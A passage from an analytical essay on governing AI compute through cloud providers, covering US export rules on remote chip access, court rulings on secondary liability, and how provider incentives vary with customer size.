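The limit applies to all of a data centre's restricted customers together. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 80 H100s to each of nine Chinese start-ups, for a total of 720. A tenth start-up would bring the total to 800, and the operator would then need a licence. Unless the tenth customer pays enough to cover the cost and risk of applying, the operator will turn it away, even if its work is harmless.

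Exporters also have to collect evidence of how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation unless it resolves the doubt before the sale. An exporter therefore cannot protect itself by avoiding information, as an auditor could if it were liable only for known dangers. After the sale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the operator needs permission to use the chips to serve restricted customers above the limit, even if the chips were lawful when it installed them.

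BIS may lack the legal power to do all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. BIS also now says that a 2023 control already applied where a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that violated it should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. A provider that relied on the old advice may now be unsure whether it broke the law. It might reasonably refuse Chinese customers whom the current rules allow, in case BIS reinterprets those rules as well.

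Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the government can fine a violator twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is larger, and wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that BIS may also respond to evasion by adding foreign companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIS listed seven Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

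Congress may soon provide a firmer legal basis. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that lawmakers have agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed. It includes provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.

None of these rules depends on how dangerous the customer's work is. The only type of work they exempt is work on systems that recommend products or content, such as those that online shops use. A Chinese hospital that wanted 800 chips to train a harmless diagnostic model would fall under the controls, while an American developer with a record of reckless releases would not.

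### Liability for what customers do

No statute specifically makes a cloud provider liable if an American customer trains a dangerous model, so victims would have to rely on general law. The Supreme Court has made similar claims hard to win.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack by the Islamic State group (ISIS) that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their services to recruit and had done too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had no particular connection to the attack. It added that failing to remove a user is not assistance unless the law creates a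 duty to remove them. The Court did not rule out liability for selling a terrorist group something so dangerous that the sale itself amounted to helping with an attack.

In *Cox v. Sony*, music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, over customers who copied music illegally. The companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). They accused Cox of keeping repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while disconnecting people who didn't pay their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but an appeals court later threw out the damages award.

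In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is liable for contributing to copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement, meaning that it encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some subscribers infringe is not enough, as Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* stresses. All nine justices agreed on the result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the main opinion.

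Under the reasoning in these cases, a cloud provider that rented standard chips to a developer on standard terms would probably not be liable for an accident, even if it knew that the developer was careless. A provider that owns part of the developer and builds it a custom data centre has a much closer relationship with it than Twitter had with ISIS, but the provider has still tailored its service to training models rather than to causing accidents. The decisions interpret federal laws on terrorism and copyright, so they do not settle how a state court would decide a negligence claim. A legislature could also create the duty that was missing in *Taamneh*.

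Unlike Yale when it blocked Napster, Cox lost a monthly fee whenever it disconnected a customer. If the music companies' account is right, those fees were enough to make Cox lenient even towards customers who each brought in little. A provider will refuse small customers too readily only if the sanction it expects for serving them exceeds the small profit it makes from them.

### Small customers and very large ones

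The profit from a cloud customer can range from a few dollars to billions, so the same sanction can make a provider too strict with one customer and too lenient with another. Suppose a provider expects to pay $50 million if a customer uses its computers to cause serious harm. It keeps the customer only if its profit from them exceeds $50 million times the chance of that harm. The figures below are invented.

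| Customer | Value of its work to society | Possible harm | Provider's profit | Highest risk society should accept | Highest risk the provider accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign start-up | $50,000 | $50 million | $5,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Medium-sized company | $10 million | $100 million | $1 million | 10% | 2% |
| Leading AI developer | $20 billion | $100 billion | $2 billion | 20% | Any risk |

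The provider refuses start-ups even when their risk is a tenth of the acceptable level, but would keep the leading developer even if disaster were certain. It would take an expected penalty of $10 billion to make the provider apply the right limit to the leading developer, and the provider would then refuse start-ups at any risk above one in two million.

The cost of checking customers makes this worse. If a provider has to spend $10,000 tracing the owners of a foreign start-up that would earn it only $5,000, it will refuse the start-up even with no suspicion of wrongdoing, much as banks close unprofitable accounts. The same expense would not affect its decision about a customer worth $2 billion.

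A fine that rises with the size of the contract, like Coffee's proposed multiple of an auditor's fees, treats customers more equally. If a provider earned a 20% profit on every contract and was certain to be fined twice the contract's value for a violation, it would refuse any customer, large or small, when the risk of a violation exceeded 10%. The fine for export violations can work this way if the government treats the value of the rental contract as the value of the transaction.

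Losing access to US chips is a different kind of penalty, because it costs the provider the same amount whichever customer caused it. If that loss were $5 billion, the provider would refuse the start-up at any risk above one in a million but keep the leading developer at any risk up to 40%.

Cloud providers have large sums at stake with their largest customers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI had also reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, about two-thirds of the future revenue Oracle then had under contract. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion from Microsoft, which promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon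 and Google already owned parts of Anthropic. Later deals and share sales will have changed some of these figures.

Suppose Microsoft earned a 10% profit on its OpenAI contract, and losing Microsoft's computers reduced OpenAI's value by a fifth. Cutting OpenAI off would then cost Microsoft $25 billion in profit and $27 billion on its OpenAI shares. Even if Microsoft put the chance of a disaster at 10%, it would prefer to cut OpenAI off only if it expected a disaster to bring a penalty of more than $520 billion. OpenAI could also move some of its work to Oracle or Amazon, so Microsoft might bear that loss without preventing the disaster.

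Officials and journalists watch leading developers closely, so they are more likely to trace harm back to a leading developer's cloud provider. But in the example above, the expected penalty would have to be 200 times higher for the leading developer than for the start-up to make the provider careful enough.

Cloud companies do not publish figures on how many customers they refuse or why, so the prediction remains largely untested. Some indirect evidence comes from Nvidia, which supplies their chips. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that Nvidia has indicated it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. This resembles the test BIS now reads into its 2023 control, so Nvidia could simply be trying to obey the law.

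Nvidia's test seems stricter than that control in one respect, because it adds all Chinese customers together. A data centre that rented 30% of its chips to each of two Chinese companies would fail it, although neither company used more than half. But the test is too lax for the November rule, because a percentage cut-off lets larger buyers rent more chips to Chinese companies. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 of them to Chinese companies and still pass, although that is more than five times the new limit.

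### What a provider can see

A cloud provider already knows who pays the bill and how heavily the customer uses its chips. Heim and colleagues think the provider can probably use this information to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and to calculate how much computing the work uses, without reading the customer's data.

The 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that speed in practice. A customer using 20,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the threshold in just under five months. But if the customer moved the model to a second provider halfway through training, neither provider would see enough computing to reach the threshold.

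The provider also cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. Heim and colleagues say it cannot currently check what data a customer is training on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, a provider liable for accidents would have to guess the risk from a customer's size, nationality and reputation, and would make many mistakes.

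A cloud provider may not even know who its customer is. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that customers share machines, work moves between connected data centres, and a middleman may rent computing power for someone else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know about their customers' customers, but that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

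It would be much easier for a provider to obey a regulator's order to cut off a named customer, because the regulator would already have judged the danger. The penalty could also be smaller, because the regulator would certainly find out if the provider ignored the order. In the example, a penalty of just over $2 billion would make the provider cut off the leading developer, compared with $10 billion if the provider had to judge the risk itself. The regulator would still need another way to discover the danger, such as an evaluator's report.

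### Developers that own data centres and customers that move

Google and Meta run their own data centres, so no outside cloud provider can cut them off. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an earlier proposal by Janet Egan and Heim, also suggests that large technology companies could monitor and record their internal use. These measures would stop a developer from escaping the rules just by buying its own chips. But a developer that reports on itself has no gatekeeper, and a regulator would again have to find out whether it was telling the truth.

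A chipmaker can refuse to supply more chips, but that doesn't stop a developer from using the ones it already has. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require its "neocloud" customers (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States to use software that can track where its chips are. Chipmakers have the same reason as cloud providers to be lenient, because the developers with the most chips are among their best customers.

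Customers can also go abroad. Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme will fail unless many countries adopt it, since developers could move to places with weaker oversight. The Chinese companies that rented chips in Southeast Asia did much the same in response to export controls. The November rule makes this harder because it applies to advanced US chips in any foreign country, but a company could still use chips made without US technology if they were good enough.

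The rule also leaves out computing power rented from American data centres, according to National Law Review, because it restricts exports and a chip installed in the United States has not left the country. A Chinese company that lost its supplier in Malaysia could therefore try to rent the same kind of chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify the customer.

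The rule also makes business harder for some companies with no Chinese customers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. A supplier would need a licence to send chips to a Malaysian cloud company that serves only local hospitals, but could send the same chips to an American competitor in the same city without one.
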